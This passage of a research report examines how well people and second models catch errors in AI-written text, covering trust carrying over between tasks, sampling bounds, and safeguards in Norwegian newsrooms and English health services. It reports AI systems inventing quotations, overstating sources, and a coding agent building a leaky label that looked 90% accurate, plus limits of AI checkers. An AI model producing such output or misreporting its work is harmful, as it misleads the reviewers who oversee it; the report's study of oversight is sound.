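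Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that the recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75%-accurate AI and 74.4% with the 85%-accurate AI. They therefore did about one percentage point worse with the better AI. Collins doubts that even this small difference would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. The instructions also described the two systems differently, using words such as "very pleased" and "pleased", so the wording could have influenced the recruiters as much as the accuracy did.

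By Collins's figures, recruiters who had accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI would have been right about 85% of the time, far more often than they were. Their extra decisions did more harm than good. The formula for errors that reach the user leaves this out, because it assumes that reviewers never spoil correct work. If e is the error rate, c the catch rate and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong, the full version is

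errors that reach the user = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The AI's error rate was 15%, and the recruiters' final error rate was 25.6%. If the recruiters caught none of the AI's mistakes, they overturned about 12% of its correct recommendations. If they caught all of its mistakes, they overturned about 30%.

The recruiters had to guess a maths score from a CV, a task to which their judgement added little. By contrast, a doctor with the patient's record or an editor with the transcript can check the AI's output against it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much effort people make than of how many errors they would catch in a document.

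Human edits can make an AI draft less complete. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, six doctors edited AI drafts for 50 patient cases. The magazine JUCM reports that the edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness and the drafts 4.34. The doctors may have cut details they thought unimportant, so the lower score doesn't prove that they added errors. The edited notes were still more complete than the ones the same doctors wrote by hand, which scored 4.03.

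Dissanayake and colleagues found another hint that success makes people relax. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, those 11 cases came from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). The researchers call the result suggestive.

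AI reviewers save effort in a similar way. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI drafts for a planted wrong figure. The model nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where the costs stated in its instructions made checking worthwhile. This is close to what Dell'Acqua's theory predicts, but the behavior of a model following stated costs is weak evidence about tired people.

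### Ways to raise the catch rate

Feedback produced the largest improvement among the programmers. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them which of their solutions had failed, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round, the programmers interpreted what they found more accurately but didn't check more often. One said that failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect a trap. Practice with the format may explain part of the rise, because the study had no group without feedback. The programmers' confidence changed little after the feedback, staying above 4 out of 5.

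A manager could keep giving such feedback by planting known errors among the real documents and telling reviewers which ones they missed. Airport security does this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray queue. If one summary in 100 is wrong, adding ten faulty ones raises the share from 1% to 10%, so errors are no longer rare. The planted errors also let the manager estimate the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors and six real ones. At a catch rate of 60%, there were probably about ten real errors, of which the reviewer missed about four.

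The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. A hospital that planted unsupported statements would have overestimated how many wrong abbreviations its doctors would catch. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the document goes out. No published experiment appears to have tested the method on people who review AI-written text.

Requiring reviewers to check particular fields should work well when each field has a source to check against. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught none of the wrong figures with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. It caught every error in the figures it looked up. Each result comes from only 25 faulty drafts, and people misread things that a program wouldn't. Still, a screen that showed each expanded abbreviation beside the original would direct doctors to the errors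 they missed most often in the emergency trial. A list of fields to check can't direct reviewers to facts that the draft leaves out.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the step-by-step records that AI agents produce. With the usual long record, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers also tried other designs and found that concentrating on the agent's steps gave people useful context but could also give them a reason to trust a wrong answer.

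A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers miss different errors. If each catches 40% of errors independently, together they catch 64% (1 − 0.6²). If they both miss the same errors, they still catch only 40%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested this with AI reviewers, using 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a reviewer who has to dismiss hundreds of them may start to ignore correct warnings.

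### Months of daily use

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show how reviewers behave after they have seen a thousand correct drafts. They might grow careless, or they might learn where a tool tends to fail and check those places first. People who stop writing notes or code themselves may also lose the skill they need to judge a tool's drafts. Several participants in *Looks Fine to Me* worried about this, and one said their programming was already getting rusty.

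The stakes also differ between experiments and real work. One programmer told the researchers that the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. A doctor signing a real prescription has more reason to check, but a doctor at the end of a shift has less time than a laboratory volunteer.

Researchers also decide which errors people will face. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted mistakes in the plans that an AI made before it wrote a document. It excluded mistakes that arise when the AI turns a plan into a draft, although according to the paper these can occur in real products.

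Few studies of tools in daily use measure how many AI errors reviewers catch. *From authoring to editing* notes that research on AI scribes in hospitals has concentrated on the time they save and the burden on doctors, and hasn't measured whether doctors catch the errors. In software, *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined changes made to 1,000 popular GitHub projects between 2022 and 2025. Where review was shallow, defects introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files. Shallow review may not be the whole cause, because these projects may differ in other ways, such as having fewer maintainers.

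The emergency department trial suggests a practical way to find out. A hospital could keep every unedited draft, compare a random sample with the signed versions, and repeat the comparison six months later with the same doctors. If the tool had changed, the hospital would need to compare catch rates separately for each kind of error, because a newer model might make fewer of the mistakes that doctors easily spot.

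## Experiments and surveys on how trust carries over between tasks

How closely an editor checks an AI product's summaries may depend on how well the product has done before, even on other kinds of work. Suppose the product has written a newsroom's earnings stories for a year without a mistake. If the editor concludes from that record that its summaries of earnings calls are also sound, the newsroom will become careless with open-ended work because the product succeeded at structured work. Experiments have found that trust carries over between tasks, though most used short tasks with right answers.

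### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who have seen a model answer one question predict how it will do on another. They call this the human generalization function, b(x | x′), which gives the belief a person holds, after seeing the model's response to question x′, that it will answer question x correctly.

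In an online survey that produced 18,972 examples, participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests, on subjects from arithmetic to law.

Most random pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate. People who see a model answer a question about a sitcom, for example, learn nothing about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used mostly those pairs in the next stage. They then used BERT as their estimate of the function. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only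 on whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that wrong answers change minds more often than right ones (46% against 32%).

The function matters because people choose which questions to give a model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else, and its user realises this. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, and its user wrongly concludes that it can do all mathematics. Suppose each user has 100 questions of each type and gets one point per right answer.

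| | Questions the user gives it | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Model B | 300 | 200 | 100 | 200 | −100 |

Model B correctly answers every question that Model A does, and some that Model A doesn't. But Model B is the worse choice when errors have serious consequences, because its user trusts it with questions it can't answer.

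To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight of them with estimates of b, the probability people assign to a model answering a question correctly. A model scored b on each question it got right and α(1 − b) on each it got wrong, where α is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. They scaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. A user should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). When this threshold was 50%, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When it was 99%, GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

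The imagined models prove that a more capable model can do worse, but that reversal is only weak evidence that GPT-4 did. GPT-4 still led at a threshold of 90%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and the figures imply that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly and Alpaca about 61%. The scores come from only 500 sampled pairs, so a gap that small could be due to chance. They also measure only beliefs, because nobody in the study decided which questions to hand over.

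### Human intuitions about newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with current models, but other studies have tested whether people's sense of what is difficult still matches what is difficult for these models. *The Shared Word* (2026) gave Dutch word puzzles to people and to language models, and sorted the puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct.

| Correct human judgements | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting |
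|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 73% |
| One | 45% | 90% |
| Two | 63% | 93% |
| Three | 78% | 95% |

Both models did better on puzzles that people found easier. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly three-quarters of the puzzles that no person solved, so a user who avoided using it on hard puzzles would mostly miss out on correct answers.

Experts' intuitions can help identify where a model will be accurate. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments more accurately when human experts had rated those outcomes as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' own confidence did not predict their accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) likewise found that models overestimate which tasks they can solve, and that newer models are not consistently better at judging this. Users therefore can't replace human judgement just by asking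 a model whether it can do a task.

Two tasks can also look more similar than they are. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied widely between prediction tasks built from the same dataset. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes models that can define a concept such as metaphor but do badly at recognising examples of it, which a person who could define it would find easy.

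### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, directly tested whether trust carries over between tasks. They had 240 American adults do three tasks with the same AI assistant, ten rounds of each. The assistant was simulated, which let the researchers fix its accuracy on each task.

| Task | AI accuracy |
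|---|---|
| Judge whether a sentence is grammatically correct | 30% |
| Plan a one-day trip | 60% |
| Answer a question about a picture | 90% |

In each round, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer beside the AI's and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Task order was random.

People carried some of their trust in the AI from one task to the next. If someone's belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was 3.0 points higher on average. The difference was 4.3 points in a simpler analysis, which adjusted less for people who give high estimates for everything. Because the tasks came in random order, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task provides a cleaner test. It also predicted the next starting belief, as long as the analysis left out participants'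 stated beliefs.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. When one system does both tasks, its record on the first is some evidence of how well it will do the second. The experiment shows that beliefs carry over, but it can't show how much of this is a mistake.

Participants also moved their beliefs in the right direction in response to new evidence, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required (52% in the main analysis). The required change depends partly on how firmly a person holds a belief, which the researchers measured by asking participants how much a single right or wrong answer would change their estimate.

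Carry-over and slow correction can compound each other. Suppose Ana has just finished the picture task and thinks the AI is right 85% of the time, while Ben has come from a task where it did badly and thinks 45%. If 3 of every 10 points carry over, the 40-point gap between them shrinks to 12, so if Ben starts the grammar task at 50%, Ana starts at 62%. Assume that both hold these beliefs as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. The AI then gets three of the next ten right. By Bayes' rule, Ana should add these three successes to her 6.2 imagined ones, which gives 9.2 out of 20, or 46%. She moves only half that distance, to 54%.

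| User | Starting belief | After ten answers, by Bayes' rule | After ten answers, at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62% | 46% | 54% |
| Ben | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Ana, if all ten answers look right to her | 62% | 81% | 72% |

The AI's true accuracy is 30% in every row. If Ana and Ben each expect to get half the sentences right on their own, Ana will keep giving them to the AI and Ben will stop. Real participants chose in roughly this way, delegating more when they were confident in the AI and less when they were confident in themselves.

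The last row is closer to open-ended work. Participants saw the correct answer after every round, but an editor who doesn't notice a made-up cause in a summary will count that summary as a success, so her trust will rise with each error she misses.

However, the experiment doesn't test how trust carries over from structured to open-ended work, because all three tasks had answers that the researchers could mark right or wrong. The AI did worst on grammar, the task most governed by rules, but the researchers chose its 30% accuracy there, so that figure isn't evidence of how well current models handle grammar.

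Other evidence on whether people separate an AI's strengths from its weaknesses is mixed. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. But the 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) trusted the same AI agent more on some tasks than on others, with average trust of 3.10 for drafting emails and 3.85 to 3.95 for advice and other low-stakes tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to discomfort with an agent that might take an irreversible step without permission. So the students may have been responding more to how serious an error would be than to how likely it was.

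### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Some successes and failures affect trust more than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI as they would judge a person, so a mistake on an easy question seems to reveal low ability. They tested this with 414 school mathematics questions. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right and did about as well on the questions people found hard as on those they found easy. But participants expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest.

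The researchers then showed each participant one success or failure and asked for a new estimate on a different, hard question. In their regression, a failure on an easy question lowered the estimate by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard question raised it by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. On this evidence, a year of correct earnings stories might do little to raise an editor's trust in summaries, because a trainee could fill in the same template. Success on a task that looks difficult, such as proving a famous theorem, would probably raise it more.

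In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI. The AI got 66% of both easy and hard questions right, while humans got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard questions. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Choosing the AI for everything gave about 1.2 fewer right answers in 20 than the best policy. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the newsroom's problem, because people saw the AI do better on one kind of task and then used it on another where it was worse.

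Odd mistakes can also make people less willing to use a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that is usually accurate. Some parents saw understandable errors, and others saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable, while advice on baby food is strange. Of the parents who saw the stranger errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable errors.

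Experienced professionals also misjudge which tasks AI can do reliably. Dell'Acqua, who ran the experiment with recruiters, also led a 2023 study of management consultants. That study helped popularise the phrase "jagged frontier" for the kind of uneven reliability that Gans later modelled. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, access to GPT-4 made highly trained consultants less productive when they misjudged whether a task was beyond it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study doesn't show which tasks are beyond current models.

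Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard tasks, but didn't find a clear effect. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The average was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

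| | Dreyfuss and Raux, first experiment | Anthis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What participants saw | One success or failure | Ten results, with a summary |
| What they did next | Estimated the AI's chance on one hard question | Bid money on diagrams of varied difficulty |
| Effect of errors on easy tasks, compared with hard | Estimates about 5 points lower | No significant difference in bids |

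The results are broadly compatible. Anthis and colleagues' margin of error allows for a difference of up to about 3 cents, which is as large as the effect of two extra errors. Their participants also saw enough results to learn a pattern. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average bid about the same. After a single failure, people have no pattern to learn, so they have to judge the tool by what the same failure would mean in a person.

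People's beliefs about AI can also differ from their bids. Errors on easy diagrams did lower how useful participants in Anthis and colleagues' study expected AI to be more than errors on hard ones did. The evidence for this is weak (p = 0.036 in a one-sided test), but it agrees with Dreyfuss and Raux. In a follow-up analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. People who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference.

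### Stated trust and observed reliance

Surveys of software developers show use of AI tools rising while trust stays low. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), a review of the programming site's annual surveys, reports that the share of developers using AI tools grew from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it and only 3% trusted it highly. Our World in Data cautions that the respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

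People can reasonably use a tool they don't trust if they check what it produces. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that developers rank AI agents among their top tools for writing and testing code but still check by hand what goes into production. In a short survey about learning, Stack Overflow (2026) found that just 1% of respondents used AI as their only resource. This kind of distrust may be well calibrated, but it protects users only if their checks work, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of silent defects.

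People's impressions of AI can also be wrong. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people underestimate the rate of AI use and overestimate its benefits on simple tasks. Most of the doctors who reviewed AI-written replies to patients said they trusted the AI, although as a group they missed most of the planted errors. News audiences get even less feedback than doctors, because few readers ever learn whether an assistant's answer about a death toll was right. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflect expectations more than performance, and the same may be true of news audiences' opinions of an assistant.

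*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) compared trust with the quality of the finished work. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will quit, using an AI coding agent. The dataset didn't record who had quit, so participants had to create a substitute label. Without guidance, the agent tended to build this label from the same information it then used for prediction. For instance, it might label everyone who works long hours as likely to quit, then "predict" quitting from working hours. Such a model has a measured accuracy of 90% or more but provides no information about who will actually leave.

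Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 had this flaw in their work, and none of them noticed it. Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such tasks were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is the maximum) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53). But trust didn't predict how complete or how valid the work was. The study was too small to detect anything but a strong relationship, so trust could still moderately raise or lower the quality of the work.

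Participants' accounts of how much they delegate were also unreliable. Before the session, they rated on a five-level scale how much they stay in charge, and the researchers later rated the session on the same scale. Seven of the 12 people with less data-science experience had claimed more involvement than they showed, and none had claimed less. The eight experts were about right on average. Some of the gap may be due to the task being unfamiliar, because participants had been describing their usual work.

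The involvement the researchers observed was a better guide than trust. People who stayed more involved understood their own model better (correlation 0.73) but finished less of the task (−0.59). One designer, who had claimed to lead the work, sent the agent only two prompts, the first mostly pasted from the instructions. The result included everything the task required, but the designer hadn't realised that the dataset didn't show who had quit, and couldn't explain how the model worked.

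## Safeguards in use: what is required and what has been measured

### Pooled and separate error rates

Most safeguards for AI text add a check between the model and the reader. To learn whether a check works, a hospital or publisher has to count errors with and without it. A single error rate for everything a product writes can hide the check's effect. Suppose a publisher uses one product for 9,500 earnings stories and 500 summaries of earnings calls a month. If a check lowered the error rate for summaries by 10 percentage points and left the rate for stories unchanged, the overall rate would fall by only half a point.

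| | Items | Error rate | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings stories | 9,500 | 0.1% | 9.5 |
| Summaries of calls | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.6% | 59.5 |

The pooled rate of 0.6% is six times the rate for the stories and about a seventeenth of the rate for the summaries. It can stay the same while the summaries get worse. If the publisher doubles its output of earnings stories and the error rate for summaries rises to 20%, there will be 119 errors in 19,500 items, which is still 0.6%. A manager who watched only the pooled rate would not notice that the number of faulty summaries had doubled.

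Sampling at random from the whole output has the same weakness. Of 300 items, only about 15 would be summaries, and there is a 17% chance that none of the 300 would contain an error. If the publisher instead checked 150 stories and 150 summaries, it would probably find about 15 faulty summaries, enough for a rough estimate of their error rate. It would probably find no faulty stories, and that result would be harder to interpret.

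### The rule of three

A clean sample doesn't show that the error rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If each output is wrong with probability p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

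p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the 150 error-free stories would show only that the error rate is probably below 2%, which is 20 times the true rate in this example.

| Outputs checked, with no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

If a publisher finds one error in n checks, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the publisher would need about 4,700 checks to show a rate below 0.1%.

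The rule of three assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker catches only a fraction c of errors, the bound after n clean checks becomes 3/(cn). With a catch rate of 60%, a publisher would need 5,000 clean checks instead of 3,000 to show an error rate below 0.1%. For earnings stories, a program can do most of the checking by recomputing each figure from the table, although it won't detect errors in the table itself. People have to check summaries, but fewer checks are enough because errors are more common.

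The sample also has to resemble the work the system will do. If 3,000 stories all concern companies that made a profit in both years, checking them doesn't show how the template handles a company that has just moved from loss to profit. The count of checked stories has to restart when the model or template changes, because the earlier checks tested the old version.

### Checks in three Norwegian newsrooms

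In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations what it costs to have people check AI text. None had measured this cost. Trattner directs a research centre on media technology at the University of Bergen, and two of the three organisations, Schibsted Media and its regional newspaper Bergens Tidende, help fund the centre. He is also preparing a grant application with the third, the small local paper Fjell-Ljom.

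Schibsted also owns VG, Norway's largest newspaper, which publishes roughly 200 new articles a day. For each one, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. The cheapest check comes first, and the people responsible for the story make the final decision.

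At Bergens Tidende, reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The newspaper doesn't currently let AI write them, but a model does write a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks it, followed by an editor. The paper's development editor gave Trattner these estimates:

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter checks the AI's short version | A few seconds to two minutes |
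| Editor checks it again | One to two minutes |
| Reporter writes a short version by hand | Three to five minutes |

By these estimates, the reporter saves one to five minutes a story, or 15 minutes to an hour and 40 minutes a day across the newsroom, not counting time spent on repairs. The editor guessed that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point. Reporters are unusually well placed to notice a missing main point because they have just decided what it was.

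The editor also wrote that the summaries contain "almost never hallucinations". Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told Trattner that "hallucinations are surprisingly common". Trattner thinks both can be right, because Johansson meant AI-generated content in general and the editor meant one narrow task. The model may make fewer mistakes on such a limited task, and reporters who know the story may spot its mistakes more quickly. Trattner can't separate the two effects. Some hallucinations may also get past the reporters, as a mistake did at the Sacramento Bee, and the editor wouldn't know about those.

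As far as Bergens Tidende knows, it has never published a critical mistake in one of these summaries. We can't use the rule of three to estimate an error rate from that, because nobody has checked a known number of published summaries against their stories. At 15 to 20 summaries a day, the newspaper would need 150 to 200 days just to publish 3,000.

Checking seems to take far longer when the checker didn't do the original work. Trattner cites a survey by the software company Workday, in which employees of large companies reported that rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved them. In another survey, by BetterUp and Stanford, each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. These figures are people's own estimates and concern longer documents than a news summary, so who does the checking may explain only part of the difference.

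Fjell-Ljom uses AI more widely. *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* (Vold, 2026), which Vold wrote with a colleague at the newspaper, describes trials on hundreds of items since January, including document summaries, press releases and draft stories. The models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, left out important context and stated conclusions more firmly than the sources did. One set of meeting minutes contained no quotations, but several summaries of it included quotations that nobody had said, though their content wasn't exactly wrong.

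The newspaper reduced the problem by having the model check the quotations in its own answer, though Vold doesn't say by how much. A program that searched the minutes for each quotation would have rejected every one that wasn't there, and Fjell-Ljom's policy is to use fixed rules instead of generative AI wherever those will work.

Fjell-Ljom runs its model on its own computer, so the model changes only when the newspaper replaces it. That would let the staff combine checks from many months without a supplier's update forcing them to start again. They haven't yet built tests they can rerun after each change, but Vold says this is the next step.

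### Figures from templates and links to sources

The AI summary of Tarnbeck's earnings call shows which errors each kind of safeguard can stop. It invented a cause for the fall in profit, and a worse summary might also have misstated the profit or left out the condition "if steel prices ease".

| Safeguard | Wrong profit figure | Invented cause | Dropped condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software inserts the figures | Stops it, if the table is right | Misses it | Misses it |
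| Link from each claim to its source | Helps a reader who opens the link | Helps a reader who opens the link | Gives no sign of it, unless the passage behind the link includes the condition |
| Model marks doubtful claims | May mark it | May mark it | Usually has nothing to mark |
| Second model checks the summary | Likely to catch it | May catch it | Often misses it |

In the first of these designs, a hybrid system, the model writes sentences with named gaps and ordinary software fills the gaps from the data. The model might write "Profit fell [profit change] to [net profit]", and the software would insert 10% and £6.3 million. Because the model doesn't write the figures, it can't miscopy them, but it can still put a gap in the wrong place, as in "Revenue fell to [net profit]". The publisher can prevent that by writing the words around each gap in advance, but the more words it writes, the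 more the system resembles a plain template.

The closest measurement is Lango and Dušek's experiment with swapped names, in which programs that copied names from the data did much better than a language model that wrote the text itself. This supports copying names and figures wherever a table holds them. A hospital medication list copied from the prescription record would not turn Cetraben into cetirizine, as one scribe did, but it would repeat any mistake in the prescription.

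A hybrid system can also prevent some omissions by using software to block an earnings story that lacks earnings per share, or a clinical note with an empty allergy field. But someone has to list the required items in advance, and nobody would have listed a condition like "if steel prices ease".

Links to sources make checking faster, because a reader can go straight to the relevant passage instead of searching an hour of transcript, but they don't remove errors by themselves. The invented cause in the Tarnbeck summary would probably link to the moment when the finance chief mentioned the Leeds closure. A reader who opened the link would find that she never blamed the closure for the fall in profit. But the link might make readers trust the sentence more without opening it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the same risk with records of an AI agent's steps.

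The links can also be wrong, as some were in the EBU's audit of AI assistants. A program can confirm that a linked page or passage exists, but a reader or another model has to judge whether it supports the claim.

Most omissions leave no claim in the summary to link to the source. A tool could instead highlight every source passage that the summary doesn't use. That might help with a ten-minute consultation, but it would help much less with a long hospital record, because a good summary leaves out most of the record. For an average summary from Epic's tool, the highlighting would cover about 94% of the notes.

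### Confidence signals and second models

A model can also mark the claims it is unsure of, or leave them out. Suppose ten of 100 summaries are faulty, and the model marks 20 as doubtful, including six of the faulty ones. A reviewer who reads only those 20 can find up to six of the faulty summaries with a fifth of the reading. The other 80 still include four faulty ones, and the reviewer may trust all 80 more because they are unmarked.

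The signal's usefulness depends on whether models report lower confidence when they are more likely to be wrong. *SciPredict* found that models' confidence didn't predict their accuracy, and Fjell-Ljom's models drew firmer conclusions than their sources did. Training models with a scoring rule like the one Kalai and colleagues proposed might improve the signal, but they didn't test it.

Abstention works best where the gap is easy to identify. If the AI scribe that recorded an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy had written "inaudible", the doctor would have known to ask again. Abstention helps less with omissions, because a model that leaves out a fact seldom has a sentence to mark as doubtful.

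A second model can check every output, which no newsroom or hospital could afford to have people do as thoroughly. But VG's rejection rate of one in six doesn't show how well its checker works. If 100 of 600 attempts were faulty, a checker that rejected exactly those 100 would have the same rejection rate as one that rejected 100 sound attempts and let every faulty one through.

| | Good checker | Poor checker |
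|---|---|---|
| Faulty attempts rejected | 90 | 40 |
| Sound attempts rejected | 10 | 60 |
| Faulty attempts passed on | 10 | 60 |
| Share of passed attempts that are faulty | 2% | 12% |

To tell them apart, the newsroom would have to read samples of both the attempts the second model passed and those it rejected. It would also have to measure its journalists' catch rate again after adding the checker, because people who see fewer errors may read less carefully.

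Two models can miss the same error, especially if they come from the same developer or were trained on similar text. This risk is greatest when a model reviews its own answer, as in Fjell-Ljom's check. The check still seems to have helped, perhaps because comparing a quotation with the minutes is easier than writing the summary.

Omissions are harder for the second model to detect as well. In the companion study to Fox and colleagues' audit, even a sensitive method caught only 37% of the clinical notes that had an omission.

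*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) tests a cheaper way to find missing content. A small language model, separate from the one that wrote the summary, turns the text into numbers that represent the meanings of words, and an anomaly detector uses these numbers to look for omissions. The method needs only the source and the summary, so a hospital could check every document without first writing a correct summary for comparison. The researchers tested it on French medical texts that experts had validated and called its performance satisfactory compared with methods that use GPT models. A doctor would still have to decide which missing facts matter, even if the detector found all of them.

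### Healthwatch England's findings

In practice, hospitals and surgeries rely mainly on the clinician who signs the note. According to The Next Web, the health service in England was using 27 different AI scribes in August 2026. The patient watchdog Healthwatch England had looked into them after patients reported errors in their records.

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a representative poll of 4,039 adults in April and on 44 stories that people chose to send in. In several stories, the patient noticed an error that the health professional had missed. One error was a wrong diagnosis, which the patient recognised because they also worked in healthcare. The Next Web describes a summary that left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A patient who remembers the appointment can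 notice that kind of omission, much as the reporters at Bergens Tidende can.

Patients can check an AI scribe's note only if they see it, and they have little reason to look for its errors if they don't know it was used. Nearly 90% of patients who had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe being used, though some of those appointments probably didn't involve one. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians do.

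The poll also suggests that people trust scribes more with some tasks than with others. While 45% were comfortable with a scribe recording, transcribing and summarising, 37% were comfortable with one writing letters after appointments. Most (69%) said they would feel more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the scribe's work. Healthwatch England wants regulators to agree on what staff must check and how.

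### When a scribe counts as a medical device

In Britain, manufacturers have to meet safety rules before they sell a medical device. On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out which AI scribes count as medical devices in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. This depends on the purpose that the manufacturer states or implies, including in its advertising.

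| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Turns a consultation into entries for a medication list, for a clinician to confirm | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary for a clinician to edit | No |
| Makes the same summary, but its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Adds suggested diagnoses to the summary | Yes |
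| Orders tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

Transcripts and summaries fall on the same side of the division, although a transcript has something close to one correct version, which anyone can compare with the recording, and a summary is open-ended. The division therefore doesn't follow the difference between structured and open-ended tasks.

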